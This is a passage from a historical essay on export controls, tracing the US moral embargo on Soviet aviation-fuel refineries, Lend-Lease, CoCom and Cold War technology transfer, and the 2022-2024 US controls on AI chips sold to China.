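Soviet engineers were also learning in the United States, fifteen of them at the Wright Aeronautical Corporation's plant. Wright had an agreement with a Soviet engine factory. On December 26, 1939, the Navy's inspector at Wright asked the company to cancel the engineers' authorizations and stop admitting them. The Navy objected that so many visitors had "needless opportunity for observation" of how the company made and developed military engines.

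Umansky protested that this was a breach of contract. Charles Yost, of the State Department's Division of Controls, investigated in January. His *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Division of Controls (Yost)* concluded that the moral embargo probably had nothing to do with the Navy's decision. Yost found that the Navy had acted under its authority, set out in its own regulations, to protect national defense. It had not broken the contract, because the agreement allowed Soviet technicians to work at Wright only while the American government permitted it. The Navy intended to make visits fewer and shorter and to tie them to actual purchases of aircraft equipment, but not to end them altogether.

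Universal and the other refinery builders were in a weaker legal position. Henderson expected Soviet organizations to sue American firms that had complied with the embargo and recalled engineers from aviation-gasoline plants. Unless its contract had a clause like Wright's, such a firm would have had to argue in court that it had abandoned the job because the American government preferred it to. This is presumably why Miller wanted an official request he could show his customer. The risk of lawsuits was also a reason to give the embargo the force of law, and in late July 1940 officials were discussing whether to bring refining plants and plans under such a law.

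### Licenses instead of requests

That law was the Export Control Act of July 2, 1940, which let the president forbid or restrict exports of war materials in the interest of national defense. On July 26 Roosevelt added aviation gasoline, lubricating oil and blending agents to the list of goods that needed a license. Australia's minister in Washington, Richard Casey, learned soon afterward that British countries would get these licenses but others, notably Japan and the Soviet Union, would not. He also learned that the decision had been made without telling the State Department.

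The new rule covered only the very high grade of gasoline that the American army and navy burned, which left lower grades uncontrolled. This gap first showed up in trade with Japan. State Department officials pointed out that most of the 9.2 million barrels then at issue was good enough for aircraft or could become so "by a very simple process." Many license applicants openly stated that the fuel was for the Japanese army or navy.

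Licensing caused the Soviet Union the most trouble with machine tools. On October 7 Umansky asked Washington to release everything that Soviet inspectors had already accepted. By his count, the rejection rate for applications had risen from about 30 percent at the beginning of August to about 50 percent in the fall (Page, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1940). He objected that the government was applying the rules to contracts signed before the rules existed. At the same meeting he asked about an application to export a catalytic cracking unit worth $74,000. The equipment for Alco's refinery at Ufa had cost $1 million, so this was probably a pilot plant or part of a larger one. Even so, the application shows that Soviet buyers were seeking the new technology almost a year into the embargo.

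The threat of government action also led American suppliers to change their terms, in effect moving part of the cost of a future embargo onto the buyer. Simonov found that in the first half of 1940 they began to demand a 20 percent advance and an irrevocable letter of credit. If the American government forced a firm to cancel, the firm would keep 10 percent. Delivery times grew by six months.

Soviet trade officials considered ordering from Germany instead. They had already moved an order for 24 machine tools there, and found that delivery took twice as long and prices were 15 to 30 percent higher. They concluded that a switch was impossible for refining equipment. An embargo by one country usually fails when a rival can fill the order, but in this case no rival could. Britain had supplied cracking units in the 1920s, but by 1940 its trade with the Soviet Union had almost disappeared.

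### How the moral embargo ended

Finland made peace in March 1940, but the embargo remained. By then American officials worried instead that American equipment would help the Soviet Union produce more fuel, which might free other Soviet fuel for the German army. Germany's share of Soviet exports rose from 10 percent in 1939 to 52 percent in 1940. On November 2, 1940, a British diplomat gave Henderson a memorandum warning that American oil and refining equipment sent to the Soviet Union could strengthen Germany within two or three years.

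The State Department was at the same time trying to improve relations with Moscow, partly in the hope of loosening Soviet ties with Germany. Under Secretary Sumner Welles met the Soviet ambassador, Umansky, repeatedly from late July 1940. The American side said it was ready to lift the moral embargo on cracking equipment but wanted to settle the dispute over machine tools first. *Memorandum of Oral Statement Made by the Ambassador of the Soviet Union* (Umansky, 1941), delivered on January 8, called the embargo "entirely unjustified." Umansky complained that Washington was withholding repeal as a reward while offering no deal on the tools. He also asked to approve the wording of the announcement in advance.

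Washington lifted the moral embargo on January 21, 1941. Welles told Umansky in writing that this would make little difference to trade, because everything it had covered now needed a license anyway. That was not quite true of refineries until February 10, when Roosevelt made refining equipment subject to license. That winter and spring Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, tried to order three cracking plants. The government committee that handled foreign orders refused, citing a Navy prohibition. Welles explained that American factories were busy supplying Britain and that the plants might indirectly make up for Soviet exports to Germany.

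So the buyer was no better off after the embargo ended. The change mattered more to American firms, which could now cite a legal prohibition if a customer threatened to sue.

### From refusal to Lend-Lease

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. One week later, Foreign Commissar Molotov sent Umansky a list of nine requests for the Americans. Cracking plants and other equipment for high-octane fuel came fifth, after fighters, bombers, equipment for automobile factories, and anti-aircraft guns. In August the State Department gave Amtorg an unlimited license to buy various goods, including aviation gasoline and ethyl fluid, a lead compound that raises the octane number.

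The first American tanker of aviation gasoline was due to leave Los Angeles for Vladivostok on August 14, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Petrol for Russia* (1941). Twenty months earlier, the American government had asked American firms to stop building aviation-fuel plants in the Soviet Union. Time magazine reported that the United States faced a shortage of aviation gasoline, chiefly because of huge and unexpected orders from the Soviet Union, which had little high-octane refining capacity of its own. Only 15 of 435 American refineries made aviation fuel, and a new plant would take about a year to start producing.

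In November 1941 Roosevelt brought the Soviet Union into Lend-Lease, the program under which the United States supplied its allies without immediate payment. An agreement on refineries followed in 1942. Sutton says that the Americans shipped four complete refineries during 1943, with about 100,000 tons of equipment. The refineries included units for catalytic cracking and alkylation, both newer than anything American firms had been building at Grozny and Ufa in 1939.

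In Houdry's form of catalytic cracking, hot oil vapor flows through a vessel packed with pellets of a clay-like catalyst. The molecules break at the catalyst's surface, and many of the products are branched or ring-shaped. These resist knocking far better than the straight chains that thermal cracking produces. Coke covers the pellets within minutes. Operators then send the vapor to a second vessel and blow air through the first to burn off the coke and restore the catalyst. This is part of a Houdry unit's normal cycle, whereas coke eventually forces a thermal unit to shut down. Valves have to switch the vessels over repeatedly without letting air and oil vapor meet.

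Alkylation uses the light gases that cracking gives off. Sulfuric acid makes a molecule of isobutane, a branched gas, combine with a molecule of butene:

C₄H₁₀ + C₄H₈ → C₈H₁₈

Alkylation produces a mixture of branched octanes that resists knocking roughly as well as iso-octane. Universal's method at Ufa used two molecules of butene to make each molecule of fuel, then added hydrogen. Alkylation needs only one molecule of butene and no hydrogen, so a refinery with enough isobutane can make about twice as much aviation fuel from the same supply of butene.

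The Soviet Union also received a good deal of technical knowledge. In 1943, at the request of government agencies, the Standard Oil Company of New York was supplying, or preparing to supply, designs and technical information for alkylation and several other processes. *Extent of Dispersal of U.S. Technical Information to Foreign Countries* (Richard 1944), written by an official at the Office of Wartime Economic Affairs, reports that the United States had provided plans and full technical information for six high-octane refineries.

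The figures of six sets of plans and four refineries may both be correct, because two of the six refineries were probably among the plants for which only small shipments had gone out by June 1945. The State Department wanted cash for the rest of what those plants needed, including any patent licenses.

Richard also noticed that Soviet engineers and inspectors had "rather free access" to war plants making their Lend-Lease equipment. They had undoubtedly learned a great deal there, he wrote, and no American agency had any record of what they had learned. Four years earlier, the Navy had removed fifteen Soviet engineers from the Wright factory to prevent this kind of learning.

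### A trade in rubber

The Soviet government was much less open with its own technology. It had a good process for making butadiene, the main ingredient of synthetic rubber, from alcohol. The Americans badly needed rubber after Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia, and an American mission flew to Moscow in December 1942 with authority to trade information. It spent weeks exchanging generalities and then toured three rubber plants, where its Soviet hosts gave no details about the equipment, the catalyst or how they controlled the reaction.

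In March 1943 a Soviet mission in Washington asked for equipment and technical assistance for several kinds of plant before any exchange could begin. By July many new American rubber plants were running, and their engineers had solved most of the problems they had wanted to ask about, so the information the Soviets had kept secret had lost most of its value in a trade. That month the Soviet side proposed reopening talks on the terms that the American mission had offered and then withdrawn in Moscow. The American rubber director refused. A year later he was still interested in the high yield of the Soviet process, and the Soviet negotiator was still waiting for instructions from Moscow.

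### Sutton's gasoline figures

Sutton writes that Lend-Lease equipment raised Soviet output of aviation gasoline from 110,000 tons in 1941 to 1.67 million tons in 1944. If so, the embargo had withheld technology with an enormous effect, but he gives no source for either number. Elsewhere he cites the American government's final report on war aid to the Soviet Union. That report counts what the United States supplied, according to its covering letter, *The Foreign Liquidation Commissioner (McCabe) to the Secretary of State* (McCabe, 1945), so it does not measure what Soviet refineries produced.

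The size of the increase is suspicious too. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* (1945) gives the embassy's estimate that Soviet crude output fell from 31.1 million tons in 1940 to about 21.5 million in 1945. If output in those years was roughly the same as in 1941 and 1944, aviation gasoline would have risen from about 0.35 percent of the crude to nearly 8 percent, more than a twentyfold increase. That is easier to believe if the 1941 and 1944 gasoline figures count different things. The 1941 figure is too small to have fueled the whole Soviet air force, so it may include only high-octane grades. The 1944 figure may include every grade, or fuel that refiners improved with imported ethyl fluid and blending agents.

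The biggest problem is timing. If the four refineries left the United States during 1943, crews had to haul 100,000 tons of equipment across a country at war, assemble it and start it up before it could add to output. The archival study *On History of Construction of Oil Refineries Supplied to the USSR* reports that the refineries missed their planned starting dates, so most of the fuel made in 1944 must have come from other plants.

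Sutton's separate claim that imports supplied a quarter of Soviet aviation gasoline is more plausible. If the other three quarters came to 1.67 million tons in 1944, imports that year were about 560,000 tons. The United States sent 2.7 million tons of petroleum products of all kinds during the war, according to the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front*, so its shipments could have included that much aviation gasoline. But this shows only that the numbers are compatible, and the 1.67 million figure is still unsupported.

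### What the embargo delayed

The embargo disrupted Universal's work at Grozny and Saratov, where its engineers left the polymerization plants about 60 percent complete. If construction began around the middle of 1938, that work had taken about eighteen months. At the same pace, the two plants would have been ready in early 1941, a few months before the German invasion. Soviet crews may have finished some of the work alone, but the urgent orders for American fuel that summer suggest that the plants had produced little high-octane gasoline.

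Sutton blames the embargo for leaving the Soviet Union unprepared, and it was partly to blame. But the plants might have run late without it, as Lummus's units at Ufa had, or stood idle long after they were finished, as the one at Batum had. Soviet officials had also spent three years arguing about their own scientists' cracking process before they approved a plant in May 1941.

The embargo and the licensing that followed also blocked new orders for about eighteen months. Although the American government wanted the Soviet Union to have these plants after June 1941, shipping them took until 1943. A refusal in 1940 could therefore still affect fuel supplies in 1943.

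The American government could not take back the fifteen Winkler-Koch units, Alco's refinery at Ufa or what the crews had learned about running them. These plants made ordinary gasoline, which the embargo did not cover anyway. The embargo could affect only the newest part of the technology, where construction was unfinished and the Soviets still needed men like Rasmussen.

American officials had sensible reasons to refuse aviation-fuel plants to the Soviet Union while it was bombing Finland and then supplying Germany. The refusal became a problem once the Soviet Union was an ally and the United States had to send it scarce fuel by tanker across the Pacific. Officials could not have planned for this with any confidence in 1940.

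Lend-Lease was much harder to reverse than the embargo had been. The American government had paid the owners of the refinery processes for wartime use only, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would respect their rights if it kept using the plants in peacetime. After the war, American negotiators tried to get compensation for the owners, but the U.S. government reported to Congress that they had reached no substantial agreement on several of the main issues. In June 1962, thirteen years after Western governments began to coordinate their export controls, the catalytic cracking and alkylation units at the Lend-Lease refinery at Guryev, near the Caspian Sea, were both operating, according to a CIA study of photographs from that month.

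## 1949 to 1994: Western export controls during the Cold War

The American request of December 1939 had no legal force, and the licensing system of 1940 was a response to war. Congress extended licensing into peacetime with the Export Control Act of 1949, which let the president restrict exports to protect national security, support foreign policy or prevent shortages at home. The Commerce Department decided license applications.

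In 1940 no other country could have supplied the refining equipment that the United States was withholding. Western Europe would be able to supply it once it had rebuilt its factories, so American officials set out to persuade their allies to withhold the same goods. Together they formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work on January 1, 1950, with seven members. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953.

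### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

CoCom was not based on a treaty. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in the same 1979 congressional report as *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, CoCom's founders probably never wrote their agreement down, and members had no legal duty to follow its decisions or even to attend. Members also kept its work secret. Without this secrecy, some European governments might have had to leave because of opposition at home or because the controls conflicted with their own laws.

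The members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it covered items with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items, which included some petroleum equipment, unless the committee made an exception. They could sell certain others in limited quantities, or freely if the seller's government tracked how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 items by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976.

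A firm that wanted an exception applied to its own government, which took the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block it. In 1977 the committee handled 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The committee rejected none of the 419 requests from American firms. Washington screened its own exporters first, and they often wanted to sell computers that nobody else made, so the lack of rejections is not necessarily a sign of favoritism.

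The Americans were also the slowest to answer requests. CoCom's rules called for a decision in 18 days, but requests had to pass through several departments in Washington, and some of the officials did not know there was a deadline. Foreign competitors suspected the delays were deliberate.

A government that disagreed with a committee decision could declare a national interest exception and sell anyway. One State Department official counted only about twelve such exceptions in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

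### What the allies wanted from it

At first the United States could pressure its allies because it was paying for their recovery. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to almost $2.5 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose their American aid, but no president ever cut off aid under it.

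The allies stayed in CoCom anyway. Japan could cite the list to refuse if China asked for ships or aircraft that Japan preferred not to sell. Some West German officials thought that without CoCom the Japanese would be less careful about what they sold to Eastern Europe. French officials accepted controls on weapons but disliked the detailed discussion of industrial goods, and one wanted France to "judge for ourselves." French officials also suspected that members sometimes blocked a rival's sale until they had a similar product.

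The Americans gave them some reason to complain. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

The most serious quarrel was over the Soviet Union's plan to build a 3,000-mile pipeline from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to Western Europe, which would carry 40 billion cubic meters of gas a year. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, sets out what each side hoped to gain. European governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and their steel and machinery makers badly needed orders. The Soviet Union would earn hard currency, perhaps as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

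In the 1920s Soviet trusts had paid heavily for short-term credit. This time the Soviet Union got better terms despite being short of cash, because the sellers needed customers. A group of German banks agreed to lend 3.4 billion marks at a nominal 7.8 percent. The effective rate was about 9.6 percent, because the Soviets also paid more than the market price for the compressors, apparently to make the official rate look low. Even 9.6 percent was less than banks in London were charging one another.

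Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations along the way. European firms had won most of the contracts for this line's compressors, but they all relied on General Electric's patents for a crucial part, the rotor. General Electric made rotors in the United States, and a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a license to make them in France.

Poland's government declared martial law on December 13, 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible, and on December 30 he banned American sales of equipment and technical data for transporting and refining oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping its rotors but did not stop Alsthom-Atlantique, and officials in Washington argued about whether to extend it to foreign companies. The State Department opposed extending it in February, according to *Clarification of the Scope of the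 December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982), partly because American diplomats were still asking the allies to adopt similar measures themselves.

On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the export ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licenses. He said the aim was "reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library, 1982), but his administration had opposed the pipeline well before martial law. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and others feared that Europe would become dependent on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology.

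On July 22 the French government ordered a French company to deliver its equipment despite the American ban, and announced that it "cannot accept the unilateral measures," according to Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. British, Italian and West German firms defied the ban too. The United States responded by barring the firms from buying American oil and gas equipment and technology. European governments also thought the policy hypocritical, because Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up sales of pipeline equipment.

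Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions on November 13, 1982, when Poland was still under martial law. In return, the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the East. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) that the attempt to control foreign firms had failed, and that its effect on the construction schedule was in dispute. The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, while Edward Hewett, a Brookings Institution economist, had told the Senate that the embargo was unlikely to delay the pipeline much. The pipeline was carrying gas west in 1984, as planned.

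Universal Oil Products could not use its American patents against Soviet refineries in 1930. In 1982 the American government tried to use General Electric's licenses to block the French company's sale. But the company already had the designs and knew how to make the rotors, and the French government wanted the sale to go ahead.

### The Bucy report

In 1976, six years before the pipeline dispute, a Defense Science Board panel of executives and officials told the Pentagon that the United States was concentrating on the wrong things. The panel's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Its four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products.

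The panel argued that a country can use a jet engine it buys only until the engine wears out, but if it learns how to design and make jet engines, it can produce as many as it likes and then improve them. The panel also thought that engineers rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. A government can stop selling products at any time, but it cannot take back know-how it has already shared.

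The panel ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching and joint ventures. Trade exhibits came last. The best methods were active, meaning the seller worked with the buyer for years. The buyer asked for specific information, tried it out, ran into new problems and asked again. Passive methods, such as selling products without operating instructions, taught the buyer little. A license without know-how also ranked low, as one would expect from the Dubbs patent.

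Bucy's panel wanted officials to look hard at three kinds of export and let most others through quickly:

- detailed instructions for designing and making things
- "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that a buyer needs to complete a production line
- products that come with advanced training in how to use or maintain them

It treated promises about end use as unreliable. A buyer could switch a civilian computer to military work, and the seller, who was supposed to report this, had an obvious reason not to.

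The panel thought the strictness of controls should depend on the kind of lead the United States had. Where both countries were improving the same technology step by step, the gap would narrow anyway, and controls could only delay this. Where the United States had made a sudden jump, few people understood the new method, and the panel wanted the government to block all exports of its key elements. Catalytic cracking in 1939 was probably a jump of this sort.

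Most of the subcommittee members worked for companies that sold products abroad, and the advice would have made those sales easier. But it would also have stopped some companies from doing what they wanted. The panel had found a pattern of firms selling know-how that their competitors regarded as secret, sometimes because they needed the cash. Fred Koch's sale of cracking technology to the Soviet Union was a similar case.

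According to the panel, active transfer works if the buyer has a clear goal, competent people and an industry that can supply parts. The Soviet oil trusts of 1932 had no such industry.

A paper mill at Svetogorsk, which the Soviet Union had annexed from Finland, gives the theory some support. Kochetkova's *Modernization of Soviet Pulp and Paper Industry and Technology Transfer in 1953–1964* describes two attempts to improve the mill with help from Finland, which was not in CoCom and did not follow all its rules. In one, a Finnish company supplied machines for bleaching cellulose, trained Soviet specialists and sent experts when something broke down. The bleaching line worked, although only the Finns could repair it. In the other, a project to recycle wood waste, Soviet specialists made few trips to Finland and nobody bought spare cutting blades, and the project failed. But the government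 was also willing to spend more on bleaching, because bleached cellulose was useful for gunpowder and rockets.

### Putting know-how on a list

Congress adopted the panel's idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, and its text repeats Bucy's three categories almost word for word. It also separated controls for national security from controls for foreign policy, such as the later ones on the pipeline.

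According to OTA, the list was far from working as intended by 1983. American critics thought it included too much, and the allies disagreed with Washington about what was militarily significant. These problems were probably hard to avoid, because Bucy's subcommittees had described know-how, in phrases like "corporate memory," as a mass of detail that belongs to a whole organization. A list of all those details would cover most of modern manufacturing, but a list of general topics would give a licensing officer nothing to check.

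The controls were also hard to enforce. Some CoCom countries had legal power to control products but not technical data. The Defense Science Board worried about American consultants who helped set up factories in communist countries, and about citizens of those countries who trained at American institutions. American export law covered both cases, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never learn of such cases.

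### Spies and false papers

The Soviet Union also acquired Western technology that Western governments did not allow it to buy. In the early 1980s a Soviet official code-named Farewell gave French intelligence hundreds of secret documents about the effort to collect this technology, according to a bibliography from the National Academies. In an April 1982 report, the CIA warned about both legal and illegal collection. That July the Congressional Research Service (1982) listed some of what the Soviets had acquired, including computer designs and software, laser components, radars, and complete industrial processes for microelectronics.

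Lists like this don't show what Soviet factories managed to do with the material Soviet agents collected. Bucy's panel had ranked engineering documents near the middle, well below training and joint work.

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold several large nine-axis milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computerized controls. The export papers described them as simpler machines that CoCom allowed. The machines could shape the curved blades of submarine propellers very precisely, which makes the propellers quieter and the submarines harder to find.

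A man who had worked on the deal for a Japanese trading company reported it to CoCom in December 1985, and the affair became public in 1987. Congress imposed sanctions on both companies in 1988. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. If they did help, it was as keystone equipment, since the shipyard already knew how to make propellers and lacked one kind of machine.

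### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers started up their first computer with a stored program in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* compares later Soviet machines with similar American ones:

| Soviet computer | First produced | American counterpart | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ural 1 | 1955 | IBM 650 | 1 |
| Ural 4 | 1962 | IBM 702 | 7 |
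| Nairi 1 | 1964 | IBM 1620 | 4 |
| BESM-6 | 1966 | IBM 7094 | 4 |
| Ryad (ES series) | 1972–73 | IBM 360 series | 6–8 |

In the 1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. An attempt in 1966 and 1967 to copy the architecture of IBM's family ended after a few machines. The Soviet Union then joined with five Eastern European countries to build the Ryad computers. The engineers designed their own machines instead of copying IBM's part by part, but made them behave enough like IBM's to run its software with small changes. This saved a great deal of programming and let them use ideas that Western customers had already found worthwhile.

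Designing the Ryad machines, putting them into production and adapting the software took as long as IBM had needed to create the original family, so copying saved no time. The Ryad machines also lagged further behind their Western counterparts than the BESM-6 had, which Soviet engineers designed themselves. This does not prove that copying was a mistake, because developing a family of computers is a much bigger job than developing one. But a country that waits for a Western product to succeed before starting to copy it accepts a lag of several years.

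Chips were harder to copy, though Soviet engineers did reproduce some, including Intel's 8080 microprocessor. Engineers can recover a chip's circuit by photographing it layer by layer, but not how the factory kept its silicon clean or controlled each step. Without that knowledge, most of the copies may not work.

### Soviet refineries in 1985

By the 1980s Soviet industry could build thermal cracking units, the 1930-era technology it had bought from Winkler-Koch. By then, refiners elsewhere had moved to catalytic cracking and to hydrocracking, which uses hydrogen as well as a catalyst.

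*The Soviet Oil Refining Industry* (1985), a secret CIA assessment since declassified, shows how far behind this left the Soviet Union. Soviet catalytic crackers and hydrocrackers could process only about 5 percent as much oil as the country's distillation units, compared with 38 percent in the United States. When a refinery only distills oil, about 45 percent of its output is heavy fuel oil. The share was still 35 to 40 percent in Soviet refineries, but less than 10 percent in American ones.

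The Soviet government knew this and planned to install seven catalytic crackers and two hydrocrackers between 1981 and 1985. The CIA expected it to finish two catalytic crackers and one hydrocracker. The hydrocracker, at Omsk, had been under construction since 1976 and was meant to be a larger version of a unit that a French firm had installed at Ufa. Work on a catalytic cracker at Grozny had barely begun.

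Soviet factories had trouble making the reactors, especially their corrosion-resistant steels. But the country also had less need for the new units than planners had expected. Power stations kept burning heavy fuel oil because coal and gas had not replaced it on schedule, and refineries in Western Europe bought the rest for hard currency and cracked it themselves.

The CIA predicted that Soviet demand for gasoline, diesel and other light fuels would rise by a million barrels a day between 1980 and 1990. To meet it quickly, the Soviet Union could buy about fifteen Western units for at least $1 billion. It could also build more thermal crackers, but they would yield less, and their fuel would need further treatment. More than fifty years after the first Winkler-Koch unit, the agency thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly need some Western involvement.

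American export restrictions led Soviet buyers to look elsewhere. Over five or six years, the buyers approached Japanese, French and Italian companies many times without signing a contract. The restrictions ruled out what Soviet officials considered the best equipment, but do not explain why the buyers reached no deal with the other companies.

### Controls, planning or a moving target

The chemical industry is a useful comparison because the Soviet Union could buy much of what it wanted. Between 1971 and 1975 it ordered more than $3.5 billion worth of complete chemical plants from the West. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* cites a CIA study that found that these purchases had not noticeably advanced the overall level of Soviet plant technology. Synthetics took 11 years to grow from 10 to 33 percent of all chemical fibers made in the Soviet Union, compared with 5 to 8 years in the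 United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany. Some of the new plants had been running for only a few years at the time of the study, but export controls are a poor explanation for the lag, because the industry was importing whole factories.

Central planning explains more of it. A Soviet manager earned a bonus mainly for exceeding the year's quota. Installing a new process meant stopping production for a while and probably missing the quota. If the process worked well, the manager got one good bonus, and then the planners raised the quota the next year. Researchers got credit for new ideas whether or not a factory ever used them.

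Planning did much less harm where technology changed slowly. Soviet industry did well in metallurgy and power transmission, where engineers could scale up proven designs. Eastern European officials estimated that copying a Western product took five to seven years from the first efforts to useful production. That delay was tolerable for a blast furnace, but a computer that took seven years to copy was out of date by the time it was produced.

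Controls probably mattered most in computers, where the United States was often the only supplier and American officials refused to license the most advanced machines. Their effects are hard to separate from those of rapid technical progress, because Western governments controlled fast-moving technologies most strictly. Most likely, central planning kept Soviet industry behind even where it could buy freely, and rapid progress in the West made this lag much more damaging in some fields than in others. Controls then probably added some years to the lag in a few fields.

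### The cost to the West

Controls were expensive for the countries that imposed them. CoCom's approval added about 40 days to most American export cases. A National Academy of Sciences committee studied the costs in 1987 and found that foreign customers were looking for suppliers outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. These customers disliked the delays but worried more that Washington would cancel a sale, as it had with oil and gas equipment. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, which sets out the committee's principles, treats Western economic vitality and a strong domestic technological base as goals alongside keeping military technology from the Soviet Union.

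The Reagan administration also wanted universities to limit Soviet access to American research. Scientists objected that open discussion was one reason the West was ahead. In 1985 the administration decided that unclassified basic research should stay open as far as possible.

Defenders of controls replied that lifting them would cost more. Defense Department studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology it was being denied, and that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. The American figures are exactly 14.6 times the Soviet ones, which suggests that someone multiplied the Soviet savings by a fixed factor instead of working out what the Pentagon would need to buy. If so, the estimate of American spending is only as accurate as that factor. The same 1987 committee found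 that the West was five to ten years ahead, but this does not show how much of the lead came from controls.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Wallerstein and Snyder's history of the years 1949 to 1989, argued that American controls would not stay effective for long unless they adapted to a changed world. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve the committee, and it closed on March 31, 1994.

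CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries, including Russia, set up in 1996. The members keep common lists of weapons and of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Each government decides what to license, and no member can veto another's sale. Members tell each other about some of their sales and refusals. Adding anything to the lists still requires every member to agree, so Russia can block additions.

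## 2022 to 2026: controls on AI chips

The United States acted alone, instead of through the Wassenaar Arrangement, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, began requiring licenses for these chips and for computers that contain them. Its policy was to refuse most applications. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens.

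The rule also covered chipmaking machines and the people who help run them. American citizens and residents needed a license to support production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days. In 1940 Miller had wanted an official request like this to show his Soviet customer, but the State Department would not give him one.

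### How the rules measure a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. American rules score it on how fast it does this and how long the numbers are. The score is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so its score is about the same at both lengths.

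Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the 16 bits gives a score of 15,824. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368.

Since October 2023, data-center chips that score at least 4,800 have been controlled. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together. The rules measure this performance density by dividing a chip's score by its area in square millimeters. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimeters and a density of 2.9. A chip like the H20 needed a license if it scored at least 2,400, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just short of the 2,400 score and the 3.2 density, so Nvidia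 had evidently designed it around those limits.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The score leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal once a model is in use. To produce each word for a single user, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times. Because the H20 has 83 percent of the H200's memory speed but only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed, it is good for running a large model but poor for training one.

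### A year of A800s

Under the original 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

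In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition about connection speed. It also extended the controls to more countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Exporters had complained about the lack of warning before the 2022 controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. But Chinese AI companies could still buy the A800 after the 2022 controls, which gave them about a year to stockpile chips.

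The bureau later extended its controls to earlier stages of production. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. This memory consists of stacked chips beside the processor, and without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

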